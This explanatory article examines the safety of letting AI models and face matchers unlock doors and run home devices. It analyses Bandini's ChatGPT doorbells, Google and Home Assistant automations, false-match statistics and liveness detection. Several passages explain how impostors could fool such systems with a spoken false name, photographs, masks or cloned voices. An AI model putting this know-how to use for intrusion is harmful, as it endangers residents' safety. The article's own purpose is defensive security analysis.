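# Letting AI decisions open doors and run devices at home: the safety risks and the safeguards

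## How a model's output comes to open a door

A smart home is a house or flat in which software can read sensors and operate devices such as lights, blinds, heaters and locks. In older systems, the owner writes rules for what should happen and when, and the software follows them exactly. Hobbyists and large manufacturers have since added artificial intelligence models that interpret a camera picture or a spoken sentence. The model's output then determines whether a device switches on, heats up or unlocks.

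Most of these actions do little harm when they go wrong. A porch lamp that comes on for a cat wastes some electricity. But unlocking the front door, opening the garage and running a heater with nobody at home are *consequential actions*, meaning ones that can injure someone, let in an intruder or cause a loss that is hard to undo.

### From the sensor to the lock

A sensor, such as a button, microphone or camera, turns something physical into data. An *actuator* turns an electrical command into a physical effect. A lock motor is an actuator, and so is a relay, the small electrically operated switch that many door openers use. A *hub* is the software or box that links a home's sensors, automations and devices. Examples include Google Home and Home Assistant, an open-source program that people run on their own computers. In the smallest projects, a single circuit board serves as the hub.

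The instructions an owner gives a hub are called automations. In a simple example from Home Assistant's documentation for DoorBird, a brand of video doorbell, the hub turns on a porch light when somebody presses the call button. An automation can also start when the DoorBird's reader accepts a particular RFID tag, a radio chip in a card or key fob. In both cases, the hub only has to check whether a known event has occurred, without interpreting anything.

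A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and produces text in response to text. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. A *vision-language model* also takes images as input but still produces text. Neither can move a bolt, so a programmer has to convert the text into movement, and there are two common ways to do this.

One way to let a model's output control a device is to ask the model a narrow question and treat the answer as a sensor reading. A Home Assistant user in the forum thread *Camera Notification V0.8 with Actionable Buttons Android IOS* sends a snapshot of the driveway to a vision-language model, asks how many bins are visible, and adds "Provide just a number". An ordinary rule can then use that number much as it would use a temperature.

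The other way is a *tool call*. The programmer gives the model a list of functions with a description of each, the model returns a structured request such as "unlock front door", and ordinary software carries it out. A well-built program runs only the functions on the list, but the model may still call one of them when it should not.

### Four questions at the door

People who answer their own front door settle four questions, usually without noticing: whether anyone is there, who the visitor claims to be, whether that claim is true, and whether the visitor may come in. Engineers call the third step *authentication*, which means proving that a person is who they claim to be. It is easily confused with the questions before and after it. A former cleaner may prove her identity but no longer have any business in the house. Residents may also let a courier they don't know into the hall but no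 further.

Not every door needs all four answers. A metal key doesn't identify the person using it, and the household accepts that whoever holds it may enter. This policy is crude, but everyone understands it. But a model's output is often a single word, "open", which stands for an answer to all four questions even when the system has evidence on only two.

### A doorbell that asks ChatGPT

The electronics hobbyist Roni Bandini published a doorbell of this kind in July 2025, with code and building instructions. It runs on DFRobot's ESP32-S3 AI Camera Module, a board about an inch and a half square with a camera, a microphone, a small speaker and a memory card slot. As Bandini describes it, the board takes pictures at regular intervals and passes each one to a small model on the board, which returns a score for whether the picture contains a face. If the score passes a threshold, the speaker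 plays a greeting that asks for the visitor's name. The board records the answer, OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper transcribes it, and the transcript goes to ChatGPT with instructions the owner has written. Depending on ChatGPT's reply, the board either closes a relay, which opens the door, or sends the owner a Telegram message.

Bandini trained the face model with Edge Impulse, a platform for fitting small models onto small chips. He uploaded about 100 images, drew a box labelled "face" around every face, and had the software shrink the pictures to 96 by 96 pixels in greyscale. After 70 training cycles, the model reached an F1 score of 0.77. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the model's detections that are faces, and recall $R$, the share of real faces that it finds.

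$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If precision and recall are both 0.77, the model misses nearly one face in four, and nearly one in four of its detections is not a face. A precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.65 give the same F1, so an owner cannot tell from the F1 alone which mistake to expect.

In this design, the vision model only detects whether someone is at the door, much as a doorbell does. Its errors hardly matter for security because they can't open anything. If it misses a face, a visitor is left waiting on the step, and if it mistakes a shrub for a face, the speaker plays a greeting when no one is there.

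Bandini nevertheless promises "computer vision face recognition" in the introduction, and the project's README, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, has the comment "for face recognition" beside the threshold of 0.7. A model trained with only the label "face" can detect a face, but it can't recognize whose it is because it can't tell two people apart. Another project on the same board, *DFR1154 AI Camera*, separates the two tasks. The chip detects persons by itself, and an optional program on a companion computer handles face recognition. The hardware is probably part of the reason, since the board's processor has two cores running at up to 240 MHz, according to Makerguides' *vision chatbot with dfrobot esp32 s3 ai camera and openai*.

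ChatGPT does not see the picture either. The transcript is all it receives about the visitor, so the spoken name is the only evidence of identity. Bandini reports a trial of his own in which Whisper transcribed his name as "Ronnie Bandini" and ChatGPT still found his appointment. He presents this as a success, and it does show that the system can tolerate a misspelled name. But anyone else who said "Roni Bandini" at the door could have produced the same transcript. The system checks whether a person of that name may enter, but not whether the visitor is that person.

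Even with the improvements he lists, a visitor could still get in by giving someone else's name. He suggests passing the transcript to n8n, a tool for chaining online services together, which could look up a calendar or a list of authorised visitors. That would make the system much better at deciding whether the named person is allowed in, but it wouldn't check that the visitor is that person.

*Privacy-First AI Doorbell on the Edge*, Bild's post promoting the doorbell on Edge Impulse's blog, says that video never leaves the device. That is true, but the visitor's recorded voice goes to OpenAI for transcription. The post also says that owners who think the doorbell lets people in too easily can rely on the Telegram message and decide for themselves whether to open the door. Bild calls the doorbell a prototype and says that more training data would make it more accurate, though this would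 only improve how accurately it finds faces.

### RinGPT and the question of who moves the lock

Bandini had built an earlier talking doorbell, the first RinGPT, in 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *RinGPT* preserves its Spanish README. The settings include a prompt in which the model is busy working and has to answer someone at the door, and a stock reply that thanks the visitor and says it can't come to the door just now. The worst this version could do was say something silly to a visitor.

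Version 2.0, from early 2025, can let people in. Bandini's *RinGPT 2.0 AI Agent Powered Unihiker Doorbell* calls it an AI agent, by which he means a program that perceives its surroundings and picks its own tools to reach a goal. The doorbell has no camera. When a visitor presses a button, a microphone records them and speech recognition turns the recording into text. A first request to OpenAI's model extracts the name, and a second selects which of three tools to use. One tool looks the name up in an agenda, one gives the time of day, and one reads a light sensor in the hallway (Bandini admits that he added the light sensor tool mostly because the board had the sensor). The program runs the chosen tools and sends their results, with the name, in a third request. The model's response to that request is a decision to unlock the door or notify the owner.

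In Bandini's system, the model outputs a verdict, and ordinary program code reads it and turns the servo motor that works the lock. Bandini first lists "the ability to unlock the door" among the agent's tools, but later specifies that unlocking and notification are "triggered by the system's logic" and are not yet agent tools, though a later version could hand them to the agent for more flexibility.

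Having the model return a verdict and leaving the unlocking to separate code adds very little protection by itself. If the code unlocks whenever the verdict is yes, a wrong verdict opens the door just as surely as a wrong tool call would. But the arrangement gives programmers a place to add another kind of check, after the model has answered and before the motor turns. That place would still exist if the model could call the unlock function directly, since software still has to carry out the call, but it would be easier to forget.

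The agenda is a list of names typed into the program, which again relies on visitors to give their real names. In a second write-up, on Ready Tensor, Bandini describes the project as experimental and relatively simple. Bandini also mentions a log of every action, which at least lets an owner find out afterwards why the door opened.

### What people can install or buy

Neither of Bandini's doorbells is a product, but the parts of the pattern are widely available. The useful distinction among them is between systems that only inform a person and systems that also act.

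Add-ons for Home Assistant mostly use a model's output to inform people rather than to open doors. LLM Vision sends images, video or live camera feeds to a vision-language model, updates sensors with what the model extracts, and can store reference pictures with a description of each. Its ready-made automation only sends a summary of the scene to the owner's phone. Selora Homes' *AI-Powered Doorbell* describes a setup in which Frigate, a program that detects objects in camera footage, sends a snapshot to a language model to classify the person as "a delivery driver, a known visitor, or a stranger". A delivery driver then hears a request to leave the parcel by the door, and a known visitor hears "Welcome home!" The model gets no pictures of known visitors to compare with, so it can do little better than guess who is one from whether the person seems to belong there.

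This is harmless as a greeting, but the same label can start any automation the hub can run. The owner can change "play an announcement" to "unlock the door" by editing a line or two, so whether a Home Assistant system notifies or acts is mostly up to them.

Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* presents face recognition on Nest cameras as a way to get better alerts. When a camera detects a face it doesn't recognise, the app asks the owner about it and saves snapshots under a name in a library shared by all the cameras in the home. The feature requires a paid subscription and is available in the United States (except Illinois), Canada, Japan and Australia. All home members in the app can access the library, with age limits for children. Google suggests that a name can also be a description such as "mail carrier". A "familiar" face is therefore one that the camera has detected before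 and somebody has labelled, whether or not that person has permission to enter.

A familiar face can start an automation. When Google first announced this feature, it suggested using it to turn on some lights. On May 27, 2026, the company went much further by letting owners of suitable cameras have Gemini, its family of AI models, watch for an event they describe in plain words, such as "Red BMW enters driveway" or "Luke gets out of car" (Google, 2026). The event can then trigger other devices in the home.

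An automation may not be able to open the front door. Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions & actions* lists locking a smart lock and arming a security system, but not unlocking or disarming them. It also warns that lighting, weather and camera position can make the detection of faces and people unreliable. Google is less cautious about other devices. An automation can open blinds and the gate of a chicken coop, start household appliances, set the thermostat, and switch on anything connected to a smart plug.

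Unlocking the door may still be possible despite the missing entry. Google's list of permitted actions includes a general one that issues a "Hey Google" command, and the owner of a Nuki door opener writes in *Unlock Nuki Opener with Nest Hello Facial Recognition* that he can already unlock his gate by asking Google Assistant. Platforms may require a PIN for such a request. He wanted to know how to have the gate unlock automatically when his Nest doorbell recognised a relative, and another user asked for the same thing. Technospecticus' *Improved Google Nest Events for Home Assistant* shows another route, in which a Google routine passes on Nest events, including familiar faces, by pressing a virtual button in Home Assistant. Google's list does not restrict what Home Assistant does after it receives the signal.

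Some consumer equipment can link face recognition to a lock directly. On the user forum of Wyze, a maker of inexpensive cameras and locks, a contributor to *Facial recognition + Door lock* describes setting up an automation between his Wyze doorbell and his Wyze lock. He saved his face in the category "family" and set the door to unlock when the doorbell detected a family face. He then went outside, locked the door and looked into the camera, and the door unlocked after a couple of seconds. He decided to keep the automation and to put only people he wants to let in under "family", with other acquaintances under "others". This sensibly separates identifying people from letting them in, which neither of Bandini's doorbells does. However, he tested only his own face, so the trial doesn't show whether a stranger or a photograph could have unlocked the door.

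The companies' newest locks open by methods other than a model's judgment of the visitor. Ring, Amazon's doorbell brand, announced its first smart lock in October 2026. *Ring unveils first-ever smart lock with 4 unlocking methods* (Wilmot, 2026) presents a fingerprint reader as the main feature. TechRadar's *'I don't know why no one else has done it'* lists the other methods as a numeric code, the Ring app and Alexa, and the lock should go on sale in the United States in the first quarter of 2027. Recognizing a face on a Ring camera is not one of the methods, but a model can still process a spoken request to unlock the door, because the current version of Alexa, Alexa+, runs on language models.

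Google's counterpart is the digital home key, introduced in November 2026. An Android phone holds the key and unlocks the door with a tap, or hands-free as its owner approaches. According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026), the key works with locks that support Aliro, a common standard for such keys. The lock checks a credential and doesn't need a model to assess the person at the door.

*Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the same November update offers early access to tools that let personal AI agents create and change household automations. A model can then control a door or heater without running when the device responds, because it can write a rule in the afternoon that the hub follows at night. The update also has Gemini ask a short question, such as which bedroom the user means, when several devices fit a command, where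 it might previously have guessed.

### What such systems are good for

Convenience is the most obvious attraction, and Yanko Design's *DIY AI-powered doorbell screens visitors so you won't even have to talk* promotes RinGPT on that basis. One better reason to use a language model is that it can allow for misheard names. A program that compares text letter by letter would turn away "Ronnie Bandini" when the agenda has "Roni", and according to Bild, Bandini used ChatGPT mainly to avoid such wrongful refusals. Conventional software can also accept near matches, with a tolerance that the owner sets and can test. With ChatGPT, the tolerance depends on how the model interprets the name each time, and the same leniency applies to strangers as well as guests.

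Bandini also argues that the model can decide on the basis of "complex, unforeseen logic". A visitor may explain that the plumber is ill and has sent a colleague, or that the three o'clock meeting has moved to two. Rules written in advance don't cover such cases, but a language model will usually produce a reasonable reply. This is the strongest argument for putting one at the door. However, nobody can have checked the model's answers to unforeseen cases beforehand, and Bandini's own list of open problems for RinGPT includes ordinary situations, such as a visitor who gives no name or who does not want to come in.

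The strongest case concerns residents who find answering the door hard or risky. A blind person cannot look through the peephole, and someone with limited mobility may take minutes to reach the hall. *Person Identification with Visual Summary for a Safe Access* (2019) presents SafeAccess, a prototype designed for these residents, especially people with visual impairments. Cameras around the house detect faces, and the system compares them with profiles of friends, family and caregivers. It then sends the resident a message with the person's name, or "Unknown", along with a picture, a description of the face and some context. In the developers' tests, the system distinguished known people from strangers with an average F-score of 0.97.

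With SafeAccess, the resident reads or hears a summary and then decides whether to open the door, from wherever they are. The summary gives a blind resident most of what a sighted one would learn by looking through the peephole. The system is less helpful to residents who cannot use a phone, or who have fallen and cannot reach it. Requiring their approval can then be dangerous, because a caregiver waiting outside cannot get in.

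## Recognising a visitor and the odds of a false match

SafeAccess can put a name in its message because, unlike either of Bandini's doorbells, it has a face matcher, a program that compares the face at the door with stored pictures of particular people. The name can be wrong, and the harm then depends on whether a person checks it.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a lecture from NIST, the US standards institute that tests this software, uses "investigation" for systems that propose candidates for a person to review and "lights out" for systems whose result stands without review. Google's familiar-face alerts are investigations in this sense. The Wyze owner's face-operated lock is a lights-out system, so its error rate matters far more.

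### How a face matcher works

A matcher first finds the face in the picture. It then aligns the face by rotating and scaling the image until the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network turns the aligned face into a list of numbers, called an embedding or template. Developers train the network on large collections of labelled photographs until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

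During enrolment, the household goes through these steps once for each resident, using photographs, and stores the resulting embeddings. When someone comes to the door, the program computes an embedding $p$ for the new face and measures its similarity to each stored embedding $e$, often using the cosine of the angle between them.

$$s(p, e) = \frac{p \cdot e}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert}$$

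The score $s$ is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. The program reports a match if $s$ is at least a threshold $T$, and treats the visitor as unknown if no stored face scores that high.

The choice of threshold is a policy decision for the household because it affects how often the matcher makes two kinds of error. The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly accepts. The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

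$$\mathrm{FMR}(T) = P(s \geq T \mid \text{different people}), \qquad \mathrm{FNMR}(T) = P(s < T \mid \text{same person})$$

Raising the threshold $T$ lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. If $T$ is too low, the door can open for a stranger who looks a little like Anna, one of the residents, and if it is too high, the door can stay locked when Anna wears new glasses. A better algorithm lowers both rates, but with any given algorithm the owner can lower one only by raising the other.

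A match score means little without the algorithm's error rates. Grother ran several algorithms on two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm gave the pair a score of 0.41, and fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from another company gave a higher score, 0.56, but about one in 500 pairs of different people would reach it, and Grother counts the result as a failed match. An owner who copies a threshold from one program to another, or keeps it after a software update, may therefore make the door much more or less likely to open for a stranger.

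The errors also differ in their consequences. When NIST published a large study in 2019, Grother pointed out that someone whose phone fails to recognise them can usually just try again. The same is true at a front door, provided there is also a key. But frequent refusals are annoying, and the obvious remedy is to lower the threshold, which makes the lock easier for strangers to open. Residents won't notice this added risk until the wrong person gets in.

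### Four residents and a stranger

Suppose a household enrols four people and a stranger comes to the door. The program makes four comparisons. If each has a probability $f$ of a false match, and the four are independent, the stranger fails to match anyone with probability $(1-f)^4$. The probability of at least one false match is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^4 \approx 4f.$$

At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, $P$ is about 0.4%, or four wrong matches in 1,000 stranger visits. At 1 in 1,000,000, the same 1,000 visits produce about 0.004 wrong matches. A house with five stranger visits a day would therefore have about seven wrong matches a year at the first rate and one in well over a century at the second.

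The four comparisons aren't independent, since residents of one house often resemble each other, but $4f$ is an upper limit on the chance of a false match however the comparisons are related. Storing more pictures raises that limit. If the program stores ten photographs of each resident and accepts the best match among them, it makes 40 comparisons and the limit becomes $40f$.

A camera might supply 50 frames of one visitor, which makes 200 comparisons with four residents. If the program unlocks on any single match, the chance of a false match lies between 0.4%, the figure for one frame, and about 18%, the figure for 200 independent comparisons at $f = 1/1000$ ($1 - 0.999^{200}$). The comparisons are not independent, because the frames all show the same face, and a stranger who looks nothing like the residents in one frame will mostly look nothing like them in the others. But the head turns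 and the light shifts between frames, so extra frames still add some risk. Requiring several frames to agree guards against a single misleading frame, but not against a stranger who really does look like a resident, since he will match in most of them.

False matches are also correlated between visits. Four false matches in 1,000 visits may involve four different people, or one courier who looks like the eldest son and delivers four times. Two households can own the same lock, with the same average error rate, yet one may never see an error while the other sees the same one every week.

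Relatives are a more serious problem for the calculation, because $f$ is an average over mostly unrelated people. Grother names twins and siblings as a cause of high scores between different people. He also cites Apple's claim that the chance of a false match with Face ID, the face recognition on its phones, is about one in a million, and its warning that the chance is higher for twins, for siblings who look alike and for children under 13. Twins, triplets and larger multiples made up 3.2% of births in the United States in 2022.

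False matches between relatives are a problem at a front door because relatives visit often, and a family may have good reason to keep one of them out. An estranged brother is much more likely to open the lock than a randomly chosen burglar. Grother thinks people may do better than software with siblings and twins, if the picture is good enough, and with faces they know well. This is a reason to send the resident the picture along with the name.

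All these rates also apply only to visitors who make no effort to pass as someone else, so they don't measure how often a photograph or a mask would fool the system.

### Current test results and the conditions on a porch

NIST continually tests face matchers submitted by developers, using large collections of photographs that the developers never see. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarises the results as of October 19, 2026, when NIST's table listed 451 algorithms, one per developer. Neurotechnology sells face recognition and has an algorithm in the ranking, but it reports the best rival's result and the median beside its own. The best rival beat Neurotechnology in each of the tests below.

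| Pictures compared | False match rate | FNMR, best algorithm | FNMR, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with faces turned at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph and unattended kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

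With a good photograph on file and an officer pointing the camera, the best algorithms can hold false matches to one in a million and still miss only about one traveller in 700. A doorbell's results would be closer to those from kiosks, which take their pictures automatically. Many of the faces in kiosk pictures tilt downwards, some are partly cut off, and other people appear in the background. Even with a threshold that allows ten times as many false matches, the median algorithm misses about one person in eight on these pictures.

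In a house where four residents each come home twice a day, that median rate would mean about one refusal a day, and the best algorithm's rate about one every four days. The people at the kiosks were also cooperating in a partly controlled setting, whereas a porch has rain, low sun and visitors looking at their phones.

Grother says face recognition works within a "capture envelope" of acceptable pictures. One of his slides sets the limits at 5 degrees for turning the head sideways (yaw), 5 degrees for tilting it up or down (pitch) and 8 degrees for leaning it towards a shoulder. A doorbell camera easily exceeds the pitch limit. If it is 1.2 metres above the ground and the visitor's face is 40 centimetres higher and 80 centimetres away, it views the face from about 27 degrees below. Visitors can correct this by looking down at the camera, but will only do so if they know about the problem.

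A bright street behind the visitor leaves the face dark, and a lamp above the door throws shadows over the eyes. A cap adds to the shadow and may hide the forehead. The nearest measurement for covered faces is for masks, which cover roughly the same area as a winter scarf. In March 2023 results on Neurotechnology's page, the lowest miss rate was 0.15% for uncovered faces and 0.72% after NIST drew masks over the lower part of the face.

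Poor pictures can make a lock less safe as well as less convenient. Grother's slides show that false matches rise along with misses as a face turns away from the camera. Very small faces also cause false matches. In his example, a picture of 32 by 24 pixels scores highly against a picture of a different person. He therefore recommends keeping such abnormal images away from the neural network.

That advice matters to anyone adding a matcher to Bandini's doorbell. Its face detector uses 96-by-96-pixel pictures, in which a face that fills a third of the width is only 32 pixels across. The board's camera has two megapixels, so the matcher should receive a crop of the full picture instead. Before matching, a check should discard faces that are too small, too dark or turned too far. If a frame is discarded, the visitor waits a second or two while the camera takes another.

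The best current algorithms can handle far worse pictures than the envelope suggests. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself among those of 12 million other people and searched for it with later snapshots. Ten algorithms ranked the portrait first even for a snapshot with his head turned 90 degrees. The test used only one man's face, and ranking the right person first is easier than rejecting a stranger, but it shows how much the software has improved. He also warns against running old algorithms, and the table shows that poor conditions widen the gap between the best products and the ordinary ones. A buyer therefore learns very little from the claim "uses face recognition" without the name and version of the matcher.

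### Differences between groups of people

Error rates also depend on who is at the door, and the two errors have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend strongly on photo quality. Too little light hides detail in dark skin, too much washes out fair skin, and a camera not adjusted for very tall or very short people captures their faces at an angle. A doorbell camera is fixed at one height and usually relies on the available light, so some residents will go unrecognised and have to wait outside more often than others.

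False match rates differ between demographic groups even when the pictures are excellent. An algorithm can give generally higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group than to pairs from another. NIST says this can happen when the training photographs include too few people from the higher-scoring group. In its 2019 study, NIST found that for many but not all of the algorithms, false match rates differed between groups much more than false non-match rates did.

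Grother gives a recent example for men aged 20 to 35, using one algorithm and the same threshold for everyone. The nominal false match rate was about 1 in 33,000. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for two men born in Poland, about 1 in 1,600 for two born in Vietnam, and about 1 in 1,550 for two born in Ghana. When one man was born in Poland and the other in Ghana, the rate fell to around 1 in a million.

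At these rates, if four young men born in Poland share a house, the lock would falsely match a visitor from the same group to one of them about once in 6,000 visits. For four young men born in Ghana, the same lock at the same setting would do so about once in 390 visits, making a false match about fifteen times as likely.

An overall false match rate can therefore make the lock look safer than it is in a neighbourhood where residents and passers-by share a background, because much of the average may come from pairs of faces that are easy to tell apart. NIST similarly notes that, in searches through a set of stored faces, the effect grows when the affected group is present both among the stored faces and among the people who walk past the camera. The remedy is to set the threshold by the highest false match rate for any group, which NIST publishes for each algorithm it lists, and to accept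 more refusals for everyone.

A system can also fail to recognise children as they grow up. Grother reports that one 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men who had enrolled as young teenagers ten years earlier. Families would need to photograph their children again every year or two. Younger children are more likely to cause a false match, as Apple warns, because their faces are less distinct from one another.

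### Asking a vision-language model "is this Anna?"

An owner who already uses a vision-language model to describe visitors may use that model instead of a separate matcher. The owner sends it the new picture with a few stored photographs of Anna and asks whether they show the same person. The model answers in text, so the owner gets no embedding to compare, and a yes-or-no question leaves no threshold to adjust.

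Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, tested face matching on models that anyone can download. They showed each model pairs of faces and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether both pictures were of the same person. Each test set had 3,000 pairs of the same person and 3,000 of different people, so guessing would score 50%.

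Many models did no better than that. The best, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1% over six test sets, against 97.3% for a conventional matcher. On the easiest-looking comparison, between ordinary web photographs, the model reached 93.3% and the matcher 99.8%. The gap grew when the pictures differed more. With photographs taken about 30 years apart, the model fell to 66.0% while the matcher stayed at 98.3%. With large changes in pose, the model scored 75.3% and the matcher 92.1%. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel observe that such models describe a person's appearance well but perform poorly on the finer details that establish identity.

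An owner can't tell from accuracy on balanced pairs how many strangers the lock would admit, since the errors could be mostly false matches or mostly false non-matches. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, came closer to an answer by asking nine open models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that two faces belonged to the same person. They could then set a threshold on the scores and measure both error rates. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal.

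FaceLLM-8B, a model tuned for faces, had the lowest equal error rate, 5.1%, on a set in which each person usually had many pictures. Qwen2-VL-7B was the best general-purpose model, at 8.5%. At the thresholds that give these error rates, a system with four enrolled residents would let in about 19% of strangers with FaceLLM-8B and 30% with Qwen2-VL-7B.

A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but keep residents out more often. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, where the household would have four wrong matches in 1,000 stranger visits, no model recognised more than 26.4% of the genuine pairs. Even with the best model, residents would fail to get in about three times out of four. In NIST's tests on border photographs, the median conventional matcher missed fewer than 5% of genuine pairs at a false match rate a thousand times lower. The comparison is rough because the photographs were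 different, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A second test set, with fewer pictures of each person, was harder still. FaceLLM-8B's equal error rate rose to 29.5%, and two of the models were close to guessing. Öztürk and colleagues compared every picture of one person with every picture of the other and averaged the scores, and they attribute the difference to having fewer scores to average. More reference photographs of Anna should therefore help, but every extra pair means another request to the model. Testing 10,000 comparisons took about 20 days per model on a high-end processor, or nearly three minutes each, which is a long wait for a visitor at the door.

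A rule such as "unlock if the score is above 90" would be sound if the models' scores were calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten pairs scored 90 really were the same person. Öztürk and colleagues did not measure calibration, but their results give little reason to think the scores are calibrated. One model produced only two different scores in the whole test, so they dropped it. For the weakest of the others, the scores of genuine pairs and of strangers overlapped heavily. Several had scores too coarse for any threshold to bring false matches down to 1 in 1,000.

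Even a well-calibrated 90 would depend on the share of genuine pairs in the test. Half the pairs in these test sets were genuine, and the mix is very different at a door where most visitors are couriers. An owner can still use the number as a raw score, like the 0.41 for John Lennon, but only after measuring how often strangers score at least that high.

The models' error rates also differed between groups of people, and the group with the highest rate depended on the set of photographs. On the harder set, all eight remaining models did worst on African faces. FaceLLM-8B, for example, had an equal error rate of 35.3% for African faces and 21.2% for Asian faces. On the easier set, five of the eight models did worst on white faces. Some of the least accurate models appeared the fairest because their error rates were similarly high for every group.

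All of this evidence comes from fairly small models, and the largest commercial ones might do better. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left commercial models out because the licences of the photograph collections did not allow them to send the pictures to outside companies. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on multiple-choice face tasks and found "significant room for improvement" in both, but newer models have since replaced them. Among the open models, larger ones did not consistently do better. The version of Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 70.3%, while the version with 7 billion averaged 76.6%.

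Owners who want to use a newer model would have to measure its false match rate themselves, which takes more strangers than most people can find. If a test of $n$ independent comparisons produces no false matches, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence. Comparing twenty friends with four residents gives 80 comparisons, so even with no false matches, the true rate could still be nearly 4%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 comparisons with no false matches.

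## Fake faces, fake voices and tests for a live person

Someone could get into Anna's house by holding up a picture of her to the camera. A face matcher measures how closely the face in front of the camera resembles a stored photograph, so a good picture of Anna can match even when she isn't there. A better matcher doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because it can recognise her in a creased or badly lit print that an older program would have rejected.

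A *presentation attack* is an attempt to pass as another person by showing or playing a sensor something fake, such as a photograph, mask or recorded voice. The defence is *liveness detection*, which tests whether the face or voice before the sensor belongs to a live person who is present. False match rates do not cover these attacks, so Google introduced separate measures for its phones, according to a post on the Android Developers Blog (2018).

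### What each kind of fake requires

The easiest way to try to fool a face-recognition lock is with a printed photograph. The attacker needs a sharp picture of one resident and has to know that the lock admits that person. Many people's pictures are on social media or an employer's website, and people can't change their faces after a leak as they would a password. An attacker can also show the same picture on a phone screen, or use the phone to play a video in which the face blinks and moves.

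Both of these are flat. A mask also reproduces the shape of the face, which the attacker has to get from a scan or several photographs. A realistic silicone mask takes money and skill to make, so most burglars would rather break a window. But a former partner has years of photographs and videos to choose from, and perhaps a strong wish to get in without leaving a trace.

An attacker can play a recording of the resident to a voice-controlled system, but the recording has to contain suitable words. Voice-cloning software removes that limit because it can learn a person's voice from a sample of their speech and then produce any sentence in it. The attacker needs only the sample, the software and a loudspeaker.

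### How a camera can test for a live person

With an ordinary camera, the test has to rely on traces that a fake leaves in the picture, such as the edge of a sheet of paper, glare from a screen, a faint pattern from the screen's pixels, or skin that looks too smooth or has the wrong colour. Developers train a neural network on many genuine and fake faces until it can tell them apart. This is called passive detection because the visitor doesn't have to do anything. But the traces are small, and a doorbell camera can easily lose them in the dark or when it compresses the video.

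A lock with an infrared camera shines invisible light on the visitor and records the reflection, which depends partly on the material the light hits. Most phone screens emit very little infrared, so a face shown on one largely disappears. Ink on paper also tends to reflect infrared differently from skin. However, a single infrared camera still records a flat picture, which a suitable photograph can imitate.

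Depth sensing measures the shape of the face. One method uses two cameras side by side, which see each point of the face in slightly different positions. If the cameras are a distance $b$ apart and have focal length $f$, and a point shifts by $d$ between the two pictures, its distance from the cameras is

$$z = \frac{f b}{d}.$$

One common way for a lock to detect depth is to compare views of the face from different positions. The nose is closer to the camera than the cheeks, so it shifts more between views, whereas all the points on a flat print lie on one plane. The other common method is structured light, in which the lock projects a pattern of infrared dots and works out the shape of the face from how the pattern bends. Either method should reject a flat photograph, but a good mask may fool both because it has roughly the right shape.

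A lock can also ask the visitor to move. Tech Times' *Facial‑Recognition Smart Locks 2026* (2026) lists slight head turns and blinking among the common tests. These tests work best when the visitor can't predict them. If the lock asks for three movements in a row, each chosen at random from four, a video recorded beforehand has a 1 in 64 chance of showing the right sequence. A printed photograph can't respond, but a person in a mask can turn their head when asked, and in principle a face that software animates live on a screen can too. The tests also make the lock harder to use for some of the residents who would benefit most from it, such as a blind person who can't see an instruction on a display or someone who can't easily turn their neck.

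None of these tests would stop the estranged brother who looks like a resident. He is alive and present, so he passes them, and only the matcher can reject him.

### Two more error rates

The international standard for testing these defences, ISO/IEC 30107-3, uses two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the test accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine people that it rejects as fakes.

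$$\mathrm{APCER}_k = \frac{\text{accepted fakes of type } k}{\text{all fakes of type } k}, \qquad \mathrm{BPCER} = \frac{\text{rejected genuine people}}{\text{all genuine people}}$$

The subscript $k$ matters because a test that stops every printed photograph may still accept most masks, and an average over both would not show this. As with matching, a stricter setting lowers one error rate and raises the other. At a BPCER of 5%, the household of four with eight arrivals a day would have about one refusal every two and a half days, in addition to those the matcher causes.

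*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's evaluation of 82 passive algorithms designed to detect fakes in ordinary two-dimensional pictures. According to a company announcement on GuruFocus, the test used about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations, mostly still pictures, with nine categories of attack. NIST kept some details of the fakes secret, which made it harder for developers to prepare for those fakes and neglect others.

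The developer ID R&D had an APCER near zero for printed photographs and screens, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test*. Realistic silicone masks were much harder to detect. Only three algorithms kept rejections of genuine users below 5% in that test, and Biometric Update, a trade publication, treats 5% as the limit for practical use. Both figures come from coverage of companies that did well, so they show what the best software can do rather than what a typical lock contains. They do show that software can detect a photograph with an ordinary camera. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* adds that combining several algorithms improved the results further.

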